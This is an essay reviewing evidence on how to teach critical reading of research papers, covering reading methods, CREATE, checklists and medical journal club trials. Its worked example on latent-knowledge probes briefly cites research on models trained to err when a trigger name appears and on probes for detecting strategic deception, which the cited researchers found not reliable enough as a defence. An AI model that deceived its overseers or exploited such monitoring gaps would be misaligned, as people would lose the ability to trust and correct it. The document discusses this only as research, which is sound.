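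The explanation is plausible and fits the finding that comprehension problems made up 10% of the behaviours recorded for students but only 2% of those for faculty. However, Nelms and Segura-Totten inferred the load from what readers said and did, rather than measuring or varying it. They also suggest that students may regard published findings as fixed facts, in which case it wouldn't occur to them to object. Shaw (2024), in *A Diagramming Technique for Teaching Students to Read Software Engineering Research Papers*, blames earlier schooling, in which teachers expect undergraduates to read everything thoroughly and often to accept it as correct. This is her impression from teaching her own course, but it is consistent with the students' reasons for reading in Hubbard and Dunbar's survey.

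These explanations may all be partly true, but they call for different teaching. If load is the main obstacle, a glossary or an hour on the methods should free students to criticise. If students read uncritically because nobody has asked them for criticism, the teacher can ask for it. Easier reading may not be enough. In a study that Nelms and Segura-Totten cite, high school students who read simplified versions of scientific articles understood them better, but those who read versions closer to the originals thought more critically about the topic. The task seems to matter too, because computer science conference organisers worry instead that novice reviewers are too harsh.

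### Studies of machine learning researchers

Nobody appears to have compared experts and students reading the same machine learning paper. The nearest studies come from people who design reading software. Fok, Kambhamettu and colleagues (2022), in *Scim*, watched eight graduate students and faculty skim a paper of their choice. The readers commonly began with the abstract and introduction, then looked for lists of contributions, summaries of results, conclusions and figures. Some ended up reading a passage closely. This is roughly what the biologists did. But Fok and colleagues were looking for ways to improve a highlighting tool, and they didn't compare the students with the faculty or test anyone's judgment of the paper.

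Published reviews are indirect evidence of where machine learning researchers find fault. In *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix*, Ghosh, Saim and Jiang (2026) took 800 papers submitted to the 2021 to 2024 editions of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, all with appendices of at least ten pages. They chose one human review of each paper and used a language model to identify which section each criticism referred to. Only 8.4% of the criticisms involved the appendix. The share was 27.6% among reviews written in 2026, an increase they attribute to reviewers' use of AI tools.

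Ghosh and colleagues think the older pattern is healthier because those reviewers concentrated on a paper's central ideas. That focus is reasonable for a reviewer deciding whether a paper is interesting enough to accept, but someone deciding whether to believe a safety claim may need the details in the appendix. Some of the reviewers may have read the appendix and found nothing wrong, but people who read ten or more pages closely usually find something to criticise. Experienced machine learning reviewers may not be good models for students in this respect.

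All of this work also covers little about how people read with an AI assistant. *TreeReader* (2025), a paper on another reading tool, reports interviews with six graduate researchers. Nearly all said they used language models to help them understand papers, mostly by asking for summaries. A newcomer who starts from a summary may skip the stage of reading line by line.

### Whether students should copy experts

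Hubbard and colleagues recommend that teachers promote data-centric reading and let students imitate experts. This will help only if experts' reading habits produce good judgment rather than just reflecting what experts already know.

Two participants in Hubbard and colleagues' study show the problem. A senior biochemist received a paper on an unfamiliar pathway, in an unfamiliar species, with techniques she didn't know. She still went to the data, as experts do, but she said she couldn't assess the techniques, and she found one result fairly convincing from the look of the stained tissue. An undergraduate who didn't know his paper's topic also focused on the data, but he explained that he was short of time and would normally have read the introduction and discussion before the results. The researchers describe him as probably a surface-level reader.

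Skipping parts of a paper is riskier for students than for experienced researchers. The physicists Bazerman studied could skip most of a paper close to their own work because they already knew what it was likely to contain, and they stopped at anything they didn't expect. Students have few such expectations to guide them. Even experts seem to skip less outside their field. One academic in Hubbard and Dunbar's survey added that almost the reverse of their own answers would be true for a paper on an unfamiliar subject.

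Some evidence, however, suggests that part of the skill carries over from one topic to another. None of the faculty in the rat study did research on the article's topic, yet they each evaluated it about nine times. Hubbard and colleagues likewise found no obvious link between readers' familiarity with the topic and how data-centric they were. But the faculty in the rat study had all worked on research involving animals, and their objections reflected this. One pointed out that wild animals are hard to use in behavioural studies because they come from unknown social backgrounds. The part that carried over may have been knowledge of methods, which a course can teach. In machine learning, the equivalent would be knowing how much scores vary between training runs, or how easily researchers can undertune a baseline.

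Observing the same people reading inside and outside their field is a better way to separate the effects of knowledge and reading habits. Jakobi, Kern and colleagues (2024) did this in *PoTeC*, recording the eye movements of 75 students and testing their comprehension on 12 scientific texts. The texts came from textbooks, so the students had no research claims to appraise, but the design would work as well with papers.

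Students can learn to move their eyes like experts when they read a paper. In *Undergraduates' Graph Interpretation and Scientific Paper Reading Shift from Novice- to Expert-like*, Gold, Atkins and McNeal (2021) tested ten community college students before and after a nine-week research program that included about ten hours of teaching on papers and graphs. At the start, the students read a one-page article from top to bottom and rarely glanced at the figure. By the end, they moved back and forth between text and figure, much as 16 experts did. The changes were large (effect sizes above 1.1).

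The result is weaker than it looks, because there was no untrained group and the second article was different from the first. Students spent about 46% longer on the second article, which gave them more time to look back at the figure. Half the experts read each article, and those who read the second also took longer. Gold and colleagues found no significant difference between the experts' performance on the two articles, but with eight experts per article, they could easily have missed a difference. They told students to expect comprehension questions but report only how the students read, not whether they understood or judged the articles better.

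*From Tokens to Structure* (2026) cites earlier studies in which programmers' eye movements differed as they read code, but their speed and accuracy did not differ significantly. In *GazePrinter* (2026), novices who saw where experts had looked in code distributed their attention more like the experts did. They still viewed many more lines than the experts, perhaps because seeing where an expert looked doesn't show why the rest was safe to skip.

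A direct test would be fairly simple. Teachers could train a randomly chosen half of a class to start with the figures and write critical notes, while the other half spends the same hours learning the field's methods. Both halves would then judge the same mix of sound and flawed papers.

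## Reading methods and checklists

Nine of the 11 students in the rat study never evaluated the article they were reading, and nobody had told them to. Reading methods and checklists include that instruction. Keshav's three-pass method sets an order of work. Role-playing seminars and the CREATE method give students tasks that are hard to do without examining the evidence, and checklists supply questions to ask of any paper. Researchers have tested only CREATE to any extent, with mixed results.

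### Keshav's three passes

*How to Read a Paper* (Keshav, 2016) advises computer science students to read a paper in up to three passes instead of once from start to finish. Each pass has its own purpose, and a reader can stop after any of them.

| Pass | Time | What the reader does | What the reader can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 to 10 minutes | Reads the title, abstract, introduction, headings and conclusions; glances at the mathematics and references | Say what kind of paper it is and decide whether to go on |
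| Second | Up to an hour for an experienced reader | Reads the whole paper except details such as proofs; studies the figures; notes key points and questions | Summarise the paper and its evidence for someone else |
| Third | More than an hour or two for an experienced reader, many hours for a beginner | Re-creates the work mentally and compares the result with the paper | Reconstruct the paper from memory and name its strong and weak points |

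At the end of the first pass, the reader answers five questions, which Keshav calls the five Cs: category (what type of paper is it?), context (which other work does it relate to?), correctness (do the assumptions appear valid?), contributions, and clarity. The reader can't judge correctness well yet, having seen only the parts in which the authors describe their own work, much like the "narrative-centric" undergraduates in the study by Hubbard and colleagues.

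Keshav tells readers to check the figures for labelled axes and error bars in the second pass, and he treats missing labels or error bars as a sign of rushed work. Error bars help a reader judge whether a difference could be due to chance, but they don't make a result statistically significant, although his wording suggests they do. In a machine learning paper, the reader also has to find out what the bars measure, because they may show the spread over several training runs or the uncertainty from having few test questions.

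In Keshav's third pass, readers start from the paper's assumptions, work out how they would do the study themselves, and compare their version with the real one. Most readers never do this unprompted. Where the two versions differ, the paper contains either a good idea or an unstated assumption. Bazerman's physicists stopped at whatever they didn't expect, but students often don't know what to expect. Sketching the experiment first could help by giving them some expectations to compare with the paper.

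Keshav bases the method on his own experience of using it for many years. He reports no test of it, and nobody appears to have compared students who use it with students who don't. The third pass also takes so long that a BlueDot participant, who has two to three hours for all the reading and writing before a discussion, could hardly complete it for one paper.

### The three passes applied to a safety paper

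*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, by Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), is a good paper to practise on because its main weakness is in a single equation. It is now of historical interest, since its language models are long outdated and the best-known criticism of it dates from 2023.

**First pass.** A language model can give a wrong answer even when it has the information to give the right one, for instance because it imitates people's mistakes. Burns and colleagues wanted to recover the right answer from the model's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Their method is unsupervised, meaning that it isn't told which answers are right. The abstract reports that it was 4 percentage points more accurate on average than asking the model, across six models and ten sets of questions. The key assumption is that a model's internal record of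 what is true will be logically consistent, so that it doesn't mark both a statement and its negation as true. That seems reasonable, and a reader who stopped here would probably remember that researchers can now find out what a model knows.

On the second pass, the reader works out what the researchers did. They wrote two versions of each question, one answered "Yes" and the other "No", and ran both through the model. They then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that takes the activations for one version and outputs the probability that this version is true. Their main baseline was the model's own answer, and they also compared the probe with an ordinary one trained on the right answers.

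The results support the claim that the unsupervised probe was right more often than the model's own answers on these questions, but the title claims more. A probe that detected what most people believe, rather than what the model knows, would also do well on questions most people can answer.

**Third pass.** To re-create the method, the reader needs the *loss*, the quantity that training makes as small as possible. For a question with "Yes" version $x^+$ and "No" version $x^-$, it is:

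$$L = \big(p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\big)^2 + \min\big(p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\big)^2$$

Here $p$ is the probe's output. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should if exactly one version is true. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would meet that condition, so the second term adds a penalty, which in that case is 0.5² = 0.25. The second term is zero only if the probe gives one version a probability of 0.

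The reader can now ask what else would get a loss of zero. Take any feature that is true of one version in each pair and false of the other, and let the probe output 1 where it is true and 0 where it is false. If the feature is true of the "Yes" version, the loss is

$$(1 - (1 - 0))^2 + \min(1, 0)^2 = 0$$

and if it is true of the "No" version, the loss is

$$(0 - (1 - 1))^2 + \min(0, 1)^2 = 0$$

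The loss can't go below zero, so no probe can do better. The calculation doesn't require the feature to be truth. "This is the answer most people would give" does equally well, and so does "this answer is false". With ten questions, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to pick one version from each pair. All of them have zero loss, but only one picks the right answer every time, so the loss alone can't identify knowledge.

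Burns and colleagues had dealt with the most obvious rival feature, whether a version ends in "Yes". Exactly one version in every pair does, so they subtracted the average activations of all the "Yes" versions from those of each "Yes" version, and did the same for "No". They also knew that the loss doesn't distinguish true from false, so they scored each probe in whichever direction was more accurate. A reader who notices these two fixes has good reason to wonder which other features remain unaddressed.

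Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* that arbitrary features can reach zero loss, and that the problem remains when a probe's loss is above zero. Swapping $p(x^+)$ and $p(x^-)$ on any question reverses the probe's answer without changing the loss, so every probe has the same loss as others that give quite different answers.

The method could still find truth despite these proofs. The probe is linear, so it can use only features that the activations represent in a simple form, and truth might be the most prominent of those. To test this, Farquhar and colleagues took film reviews that a model had to classify as positive or negative, and added a sentence saying that someone called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, chosen at random. Probes trained on these prompts tended to predict Alice's opinion instead of the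 sentiment of the review.

In another experiment, they added "banana" to some prompts and "shed" to the rest, and the probes often sorted the reviews by that word. The probes could do this even though both versions in a pair contain the same word, because "the answer is positive and the word is banana, or the answer is negative and the word is shed" is true of exactly one of them. Probes trained on the right answers could still recover the sentiment, so the added words had not erased it from the activations.

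The experiments show that the method can fail when some other feature is prominent, but not what the original probes had found, since the original prompts didn't mention Alice. Burns had argued in a companion post that a model probably has only a few features that behave like truth, so a little extra information would be enough to tell them apart. He may be right, but the loss can't provide that information.

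Much of the later work went back to using labelled examples. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen, Brumley et al., 2023) trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Probes trained on correct answers to prompts without the name could usually still find the right answer when it appeared. *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai et al., 2025) trained probes on examples of honest and deceptive text. The probes separated honest from deceptive replies well in the researchers' tests, but the researchers did not consider them reliable enough as a defence.

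This example makes the third pass look more effective than it is, because a reader can check an equation with a pencil and because finding a flaw is much easier for someone who knows there is one. Mentally re-creating a study would not reveal a bug in the code or a mislabelled dataset. For a fairer exercise, an instructor could hand out the loss function before mentioning Farquhar and colleagues, and ask what else would give a loss of zero.

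### Role-playing seminars

In an ordinary paper-reading seminar, one student summarises the paper and the others listen. Jacobson and Raffel complain in *role playing seminar* that listeners soon learn to ask questions like "How efficient is this method?", which fit almost any paper and don't require having read it. In the format they describe, everyone reads the paper and prepares one of seven roles, which rotate from week to week.

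| Role | What the student brings to class |
|---|---|
| Scientific peer reviewer | A full conference review, with a recommendation to accept or reject |
| Archaeologist | One older paper that influenced this one, and one newer paper that cites it |
| Academic researcher | A follow-up project that this paper makes possible |
| Industry practitioner | A pitch for a product using the method, with a positive and a negative impact |
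| Hacker | A working version of a small part of the method |
| Private investigator | The background of one of the authors, and what led them to the project |
| Social impact assessor | Effects on society that the authors missed |

The reviewer and hacker roles help students most with critical reading. A reviewer has to reach a verdict and defend it. If all the reviewers agree, the instructor can argue the opposite so that they have to justify their verdict. The hacker does part of Keshav's third pass in code, which makes missing details hard to overlook. Since this takes longer, each student in Jacobson's course is the hacker once a term, and that week counts double. He also asks everyone to bring an alternative title or an experiment missing from the paper. The newer paper that the archaeologist presents may well be a rebuttal, which students would miss if they read only the assigned paper.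 For example, if the assigned paper is the one by Burns and colleagues, the newer paper could be the one by Farquhar and colleagues.

Jacobson and Raffel used the format in four graduate courses between 2015 and 2020. Their evidence for it is favourable student evaluations and their own impressions. They were struck by how deep the analysis could go. They did not test how well students read, and they acknowledge that graduate students who choose an advanced course are an unusually favourable group. Marks are not good evidence of reading skill either, because they were generous and tended towards 100%.

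In an early version, an "ethicist from the future" judged each paper's effect on the world, but most students described similar effects whatever the paper said, often unrealistic Terminator-style catastrophes. Members of an AI safety group could easily do the same, repeating general worries about AI instead of examining the paper. Raffel's students also told him they would have liked to hear his opinion more often. Novices get practice from discussing papers with each other, but they also need someone to correct their mistakes.

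Others have since changed the reviewer's role in ways that could discourage blanket suspicion. In *Role Playing Discussion*, a guide for a 2026 course on machine learning in society, the reviewer has to write a review that is critical but not necessarily negative. The course described in the University of Washington's *Reading commentaries* splits the role between two students, one of whom has to argue for the paper. This forces that student to say what the paper's evidence establishes. Neither page reports whether these changes improve students' judgment.

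### CREATE

Biology teachers at the City College of New York developed CREATE, which stands for Consider, Read, Elucidate the hypotheses, Analyse and interpret the data, and Think of the next Experiment. Its most unusual feature is that teachers hold back the title, the authors' names, the abstract and the discussion, so students have to interpret the results before they read the authors' interpretation. Smith and Paradise (2022), in *Teaching the process of science with primary literature*, explain that this keeps the authors' conclusions from biasing students' analysis. Keshav's first pass, by contrast, begins with the abstract and ends with the conclusions.

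Hoskins, Lopatto and Stevens (2011), in *The C.R.E.A.T.E. Approach to Primary Literature*, set out the steps:

1. Consider: students draw a map of the concepts in the introduction and note what they need to look up.
2. Read: they define unfamiliar words, label the figures, and sketch what the researchers physically did to get each result.
3. Elucidate the hypotheses: they write down the question behind each figure and give the figure a new title in their own words.
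4. Analyse: they fill in a template for each figure, work out what the data mean, and connect the figures in a map of the whole study.
5. Think of the next experiment: they design two follow-up studies.

In class, small groups act as grant panels and choose which of the proposed studies to fund. Students usually read several papers from one laboratory in order of publication, so they can compare their follow-up study with what the researchers did next. Late in the term they email questions to the authors, 60–75% of whom reply.

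A teacher could hand out only the method and tables from a machine learning paper and ask students to write the abstract. The captions would need editing, since they often include the conclusion. Students who wrote an abstract for the paper by Burns and colleagues might say that a probe was more accurate than the model's answers, and then notice the word "knowledge" in the published abstract.

*Self-ratings and tests.* The first report on the method, *Selective use of the primary literature transforms the classroom* (2007), found that students became better at reading and critically analysing data. Hoskins, Lopatto and Stevens then surveyed students in seven classes at City College on the first and last days of the semester, without a control group. Self-ratings rose on six scales, such as decoding papers and interpreting data, by 0.74 to 1.00 times the standard deviation of individual students'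 changes.

*Testing CREATE at Community Colleges* (Kenyon, Onorato and colleagues, 2016) shows how far self-ratings can exceed tested skill. Teachers at seven two-year colleges attended a four-and-a-half-day workshop and then taught a CREATE course to a total of 123 students. The students rated themselves before and after, and most also took two tests. In one, they designed an experiment to check a claim. In the other, which is much closer to critical reading, they saw some data with a proposed conclusion and had to say whether they agreed and why.

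| Measure | Effect size |
|---|---|
| Self-rated understanding | 1.5 |
| Self-rated skills | 1.2 |
| Self-rated ability to read and analyse papers | 0.72 |
| Test: designing an experiment | 0.29 |
| Test: fewer illogical reasons for accepting or rejecting a conclusion | 0.12 |
| Test: more logical reasons | No gain |

Students' estimate of their gain in skills was about four times their gain in experimental design and ten times the drop in illogical reasons. The effects are small and may still overstate the method's benefit, because Kenyon and colleagues had no control group and left out a course at another college whose teacher had not used the CREATE tools enough. Leaving out that course makes sense when testing whether the method can work, but a program adopting it would have some teachers like that.

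*Comparisons with other teaching.* A semester-long course on papers will probably improve students' reading somewhat, whatever method it uses. *The CREATE Method Does Not Result in Greater Gains in Critical Thinking* (Segura-Totten and Dalman, 2013) therefore compared CREATE with less structured discussion of papers in a required cell biology class. Both groups improved at critical thinking, but the CREATE students did not improve significantly more, and the two groups reported similar gains. One class at one university can't prove that the methods are equally good, and *Letter to the Editor* (Hoskins and Kenyon, 2014) responded on behalf of CREATE. The study is still the most direct test of whether the method's structure adds anything.

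Goodwin, Shapiro and colleagues (2023), in *Synthesizing Research Narratives to Reveal the Big Picture*, got a better result with a modified version of CREATE at the University of California, Los Angeles. Each student presented a paper to a journal club. Students in the later classes first worked through the CREATE steps and drew a map of the paper's whole argument. A researcher scored anonymized slides from 23 of their presentations and from 25 by students who took the course before the change. The CREATE group scored higher overall, with an effect size of 0.64. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.1 to 1.2, because there were so few presentations.

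The largest improvement, 0.96, was in explaining and criticising methods. It is also the most convincing, because it is the only one of the team's nine comparisons that would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons. Data analysis, which matters at least as much for critical reading, improved by 0.44, a difference that could be due to chance. Students reported using the data analysis templates less than any other step.

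Two other things changed when CREATE was introduced. Before CREATE, the instructor usually walked each student through the paper in a one-to-one meeting. In later classes, the student explained the paper and the instructor asked questions. Those classes also practised on a sample article with extensive feedback. Either change might have helped without CREATE. The scoring categories also closely matched the CREATE steps, so students who had followed the steps were more likely to put the content being scored on their slides.

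*A course for graduate students.* The students in *Critical Analysis of Primary Literature in a Master's-Level Class* (Abdullah, Parris and colleagues, 2015) are the closest match to those in AI safety programs. They were doing thesis research at the University of California, San Diego while taking a ten-week course that borrowed CREATE's grant panels. The papers they read were well chosen. One had flaws in design and interpretation that students could find without expert knowledge. Two others studied the same question and reached opposite conclusions, so students had to work out which had the stronger evidence.

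Thirty-three students took a written test before and after the course. Half started with one version and half with the other, and the markers didn't know which tests were from before the course. Students became more confident that they could analyse data and evaluate authors' conclusions. On the test, they got better at proposing an experiment that fitted its purpose, and improved somewhat at interpreting controls and at quantitative analysis. Their scores on questions about interpretation, inference and evaluation did not change significantly.

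That result is discouraging, since the flawed and conflicting papers were meant to teach evaluation. However, a study of this size would often miss an improvement smaller than about half a standard deviation, and the test used short descriptions of invented experiments instead of whole papers. Students may have learned to find flaws in papers even though the test didn't detect it.

The evidence for CREATE is unusually good for a reading method. *Reading Primary Scientific Literature* (Goudsouzian and Hsu, 2023) found 74 published approaches to teaching undergraduates to read papers, most of them from biology. Many came with no data on whether students learned anything, and teachers had assessed all but one at just a single institution each.

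### Checklists for machine learning papers

A checklist can stop students from forgetting to look for something, though it doesn't tell them how to read. It helps most with omissions, because a baseline that the researchers never ran is harder to notice than a badly drawn graph.

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, introduced a checklist for authors in 2021. Authors answer each question with yes, no or not applicable and give a short justification. The questions cover whether the claims in the abstract and introduction match the results, what the limitations are, whether the paper gives enough detail to reproduce the experiments, and whether it reports error bars and explains what they measure. Other questions cover computing resources, ethics and safeguards against misuse.

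A student can use the authors' checklist answers to find where the evidence should be, then check it. The answers themselves deserve less trust, because authors who want their paper accepted have a reason to say yes, and those who overclaim in the abstract may sincerely believe that their claims match their results.

*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) is a checklist for research that uses machine learning to answer scientific questions, such as whether a model can predict civil wars. Its 32 questions focus more on data than the NeurIPS checklist does. Several concern *leakage*, in which information from the test data gets into training and makes a model look more accurate than it is. Readers of safety papers can use these questions too. For instance, if a probe for detecting deception was trained on near-copies of its test examples, its score is weak evidence of how it would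 do on new ones.

REFORMS is based on a review of past failures and the agreement of 19 researchers from several fields, which is a better basis than one person's experience. But Kapoor and colleagues present it as a resource for authors, referees and journals, and nobody appears to have tested whether either checklist helps students judge papers better. The closest evidence comes from randomised trials at medical journals, where reminding reviewers of the main checklist items did not make the published papers more complete.

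Long checklists also encourage box-ticking, and a teacher may prefer a shorter list, such as the four questions used in a University of Amsterdam course. Even a good general question only helps a reader who can answer it. A student using the NeurIPS question about claims would go back to the title of the paper by Burns and colleagues and ask whether the experiments really show knowledge, but the question would not prompt the student to work out what else gives a loss of zero.

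## Trials of journal clubs and critical appraisal courses

The first recorded medical journal clubs met in London between 1835 and 1854, and William Osler started one at McGill University in 1875 (Cetnar, 2021, *Model for implementation of a modern journal club in medical physics residency*). Members mainly wanted to keep up with new work, because medical texts were expensive and hard to get. Today's clubs also aim to teach critical appraisal, and since the 1980s researchers have run randomised trials to see whether they do.

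### Two early trials

In *Impact of a medical journal club on house-staff reading habits*, Linzer, Brown and colleagues (1988) randomly assigned 44 interns (newly qualified hospital doctors) to a journal club or a series of seminars. The club group attended five meetings on average, and 86% of them reported better reading habits, compared with none of the seminar group. The club group also gained more on a test of epidemiology and statistics. But both groups improved only slightly at appraising a test article, with no significant difference between them.

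The largest effect is also the least reliable, because the interns knew which group they were in, and someone who has just finished a club may feel they ought to say it helped. Linzer and colleagues concluded that a club is a powerful motivator of critical reading, but "critical" goes beyond their results. The interns said they read better, but they didn't appraise the article any better. However, a trial with about 22 people per group will often miss an effect smaller than about 0.8 standard deviations, so the club may have produced a moderate improvement in appraisal that the test didn't detect.

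A later trial was larger but tested only a half-day workshop. Taylor, Reeves and colleagues (2004), in *Critical appraisal skills training for health care professionals*, randomly assigned 145 English doctors, other health workers and managers to the workshop or a waiting list. In the workshop, small groups appraised a systematic review, which gathers and weighs the existing research on a question. Six months later, both groups answered 18 knowledge questions and wrote a critique of a different review. The markers didn't know who had been assigned to the workshop.

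| Outcome | Advantage of the workshop group | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (−18 to 18) | 2.6 | 0.6 to 4.6 |
| Confidence in appraising (6 to 30) | 1.4 | −0.5 to 3.3 |
| Critique: judging methods (1 to 5) | 0.6 | −0.8 to 1.9 |
| Critique: judging results (1 to 5) | 1.2 | 0.01 to 2.4 |
| Critique: judging relevance (1 to 5) | 0.3 | −0.8 to 1.4 |

The knowledge gain is fairly convincing. Taylor and colleagues put it at 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations, but they also report a standard deviation of about 5 points, which would make the gain about 0.5. The evidence from the critiques is much weaker. Only 21 of the 73 people in the workshop group returned one, compared with 43 of the 72 on the waiting list, and those who responded six months later were probably keener than the rest. The confidence interval for the gain in judging results only just excludes zero, and the gain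 was no longer significant when the researchers compared people by whether they had attended. The published standard deviations for the critiques are as high as 2.8, but scores between 1 and 5 can't have a standard deviation much above 2, so either the scale or the figures must be wrong.

The workshop cost about £250 per person, of which £140 was the value of the participants' time. Taylor and colleagues concluded that their findings challenged the policy of paying for one-off courses like theirs.

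### What the reviews found

In *What is the evidence that postgraduate teaching in evidence based medicine changes anything?*, Coomarasamy and Khan (2004) reviewed 23 studies, only four of which were randomised trials. They compared stand-alone classroom courses with integrated teaching, which starts from the patients that learners are treating. Both seemed to improve knowledge, but only integrated teaching seemed to improve skills, attitudes and behaviour as well, so they recommended moving the teaching from classrooms into clinical practice.

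For critical appraisal, this recommendation rests on two studies, neither of which tested appraisal skill. One was a randomised trial in which librarians taught trainees to turn problems from the day's ward round into questions and search the literature for answers. The other had no control group and relied on participants' ratings of their own skills. Coomarasamy and Khan nevertheless say there is good evidence that integrated teaching improves appraisal. Their table of studies omits the appraisal result from Linzer's trial and records no change in reading habits, although Linzer's abstract gives 86% against 0%.

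They may still be right about integrated teaching. The physicists Bazerman studied became critical when they were thinking of using a result, and a doctor with a patient to treat has a similar reason to be critical. In a safety program, the equivalent would be discussing a paper just before a fellow builds on its method.

Harris and colleagues reviewed 18 studies of journal clubs in 2011. *From Learning to Decision-Making* (Ismail, Al Khansa and colleagues, 2017) reports that the review found greater confidence in appraisal in all seven studies that measured it, higher scores on appraisal tests in five of seven, and improved reading behaviour in only five of 11. The test results are more encouraging than anything in the two early trials. But a count of studies gives a small, weak study as much weight as a large trial, and it doesn't show how big the gains were.

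Reviews with stricter inclusion criteria have found few trials. Cochrane's *Teaching critical appraisal skills in healthcare settings* covers only controlled studies of qualified health professionals, and it includes three trials with 272 participants in total. Two of the three reported significant gains in knowledge, and the reviewers concluded that short courses may bring "modest gains". The review's current citation is dated 2022, but its searches ended in June 2011. SUPPORT Summaries (2016), which grades the strength of evidence in such reviews, rated the evidence on appraisal skill as very low certainty and called the effect uncertain.

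*The use of journal clubs to teach evidence-based medicine to health professionals* (Ilic, de Voogt and Oldroyd, 2020) gives the only pooled estimate, from a *meta-analysis* of five randomised trials with 378 participants. A meta-analysis averages study results, usually giving more weight to the more precise studies. Journal clubs improved knowledge by 0.15 standard deviations more than other kinds of teaching, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.09 to 0.39. If the true effect were 0.15, the average club member would know more than about 56% of the people taught in other ways.

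Ilic and colleagues concluded that there was insufficient evidence that clubs work. The comparison groups were learning too, so clubs may still teach something. The interval makes it unlikely that a club teaches knowledge much better than another kind of class. It doesn't show whether clubs improve people's judgment of a whole paper, because a person can know what a confidence interval is and still not notice that a paper lacks one.

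Reviews that include students are more positive. *A systematic review of the effectiveness of journal clubs in undergraduate medicine* (Bello and Grant, 2023) reports benefits for undergraduates, but no sign that these carry over into medical practice or affect patients. *What are the effects of teaching Evidence-Based Health Care (EBHC)* (Bala, Poklepović Peričić and colleagues, 2021) summarises 22 reviews covering 141 studies. Knowledge generally improved at every level of training. Skills improved among undergraduates but less so among postgraduates, who are closer in age and experience to most people in AI safety programs.

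### Whether the format matters

If ordinary clubs do little for appraisal, better-run ones might do more. Wenke, Thomas and colleagues (2018), in *The effectiveness and feasibility of TREAT (Tailoring Research Evidence and Theory)*, tested this with nine existing clubs of Australian dietitians, physiotherapists and other health workers. They ran a *cluster randomised trial*, meaning that they assigned whole clubs by chance instead of individuals. Four clubs carried on as usual, which generally meant that one member chose an article, appraised it alone and presented it. In the other five, an academic facilitator led the discussion and the whole group worked through an appraisal checklist together. These clubs also set goals at the start and circulated articles in advance. The researchers had drawn these and other features, 11 in all, from two reviews of what makes clubs effective. (One was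 food, which members didn't always bring.)

Members took the yes-or-no ACE test before and after six monthly meetings. They also rated their own knowledge.

| Average score | Structured clubs, before | After | Usual clubs, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-rated knowledge (out of 98) | 63.8 | 68.1 | 66.2 | 66.9 |
| Test: appraisal questions (out of 7) | 4.2 | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.4 |
| Test: total (out of 15) | 9.2 | 9.3 | 9.0 | 9.1 |

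Members of the structured clubs were significantly more satisfied with how their club was organised, but their test scores rose no more than anyone else's. Their average self-rating rose by more than four points, which would have looked encouraging in a survey of those clubs alone, but the rise was not significantly different from that in the usual clubs.

The trial has several weaknesses. Only 80 of the 126 members completed both rounds, and members attended an average of 3.8 of the six meetings. Nine clubs are too few for chance to even out the groups, and the structured clubs ended up with 23 of the 25 dietitians and none of the 23 speech pathologists. The test may also be too crude to detect small improvements, since guessing would give a score of 7.5 out of 15.

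Wenke and colleagues also describe an earlier six-month study of 93 clinicians in structured clubs, which found significant gains on an adapted version of the Fresno test. The Fresno test may be better at detecting improvement, but the study had no control group.

Some trials have found that journal clubs improve critical appraisal. Wenke and colleagues cite one in which surgeons in a club did better than a control group on an objective test. *A Moderated Journal Club Is More Effective than an Internet Journal Club* (McLeod, MacRae and colleagues, 2010) reports a randomised trial at several centres in which trainee surgeons scored higher on appraisal after a moderated club than after an online one. This is a reason for caution about moving a group's discussion to a chat channel, but the comparison can't show how much the moderated club taught, since an online club may teach very little.

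Active discussion may help people apply a paper more than it helps them criticise it. Fu, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Education Research*, alternated two formats over four monthly meetings for neurology residents in Los Angeles. In the traditional format, a resident presented the paper and took questions. In the active one, each year group prepared answers about one section, and a faculty member guided the discussion. About half of those present spoke in the active meetings, compared with less than a third in the traditional ones. Residents took a ten-question test on the paper before and after each meeting.

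Scores on questions about applying the paper to patients improved by 48 percentage points more in the active format. Scores on questions about the study's methods improved by only 6 points more, with a standard error of 12, so the true difference could be a large gain or a sizeable loss. The 48-point difference is also unreliable, because each test had only three to five questions about patients, which makes the gain about two questions, and the residents completed only 19 tests after the four meetings. Each format also covered only two papers, and those in the active meetings may have been easier to apply. Fu and colleagues sent out another test a month after each meeting to see what residents retained, but left the results out of their analysis because three or fewer residents replied.

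The residents also complained that they had no time to read the papers, so the program's next format required no preparation (Fu, Elting and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring neurology resident experiences with a no-prep journal club*). Residents heard the background and the research question, designed a study in small groups, and only then saw what the researchers had done. This is a group version of Keshav's third pass. In interviews, nine residents said they felt freer to speak because nobody was supposed to have read the paper, and that designing a study quickly exposed what they didn't know. The format would be easy to copy for machine learning papers, but nobody tested whether it improved the residents' appraisal.

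### Why the reviews disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from what researchers count as skill. In different studies, they have measured it with a critique of a whole article, a multiple-choice test, or a self-rating. Coomarasamy and Khan define appraisal skill as applying knowledge accurately to a given problem, such as calculating how many patients doctors must treat to help one of them. This is useful, but someone who can do it may still miss a biased comparison.

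Some researchers also report students' ratings of their own skill as if they had tested it. Sasannia, Amini and colleagues (2022), in *Critical Appraisal Skills Training to Undergraduate Medical Students*, assigned 256 Iranian students to online training or no training and tested them a month later. Knowledge was much higher in the trained group, with an effect size of 1.78. The researchers also report an effect of 0.44 on appraisal skill, which the students rated themselves. But the reported averages of 33.95 and 33.4, with standard deviations of about 8 and 10, give an effect size of 0.06. The averages are also impossibly high, since four ratings on a five-point scale can't add up to more than 20. The 0.44 is an error, and a review that included it would overstate the evidence that courses work.

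A course will also usually look better when compared with no teaching than with another class, and better still in a study without a control group. Many of the studies are very small. *What Are the Effects of Teaching Evidence-Based Health Care (EBHC)* (Young, Rohwer and colleagues, 2014) includes before-and-after studies of eight and nine residents. It is the earlier version of the overview by Bala and colleagues. In another study it includes, 29 residents in a quarterly club rated their skills as improved, but least so in appraising evidence and applying it to patients.

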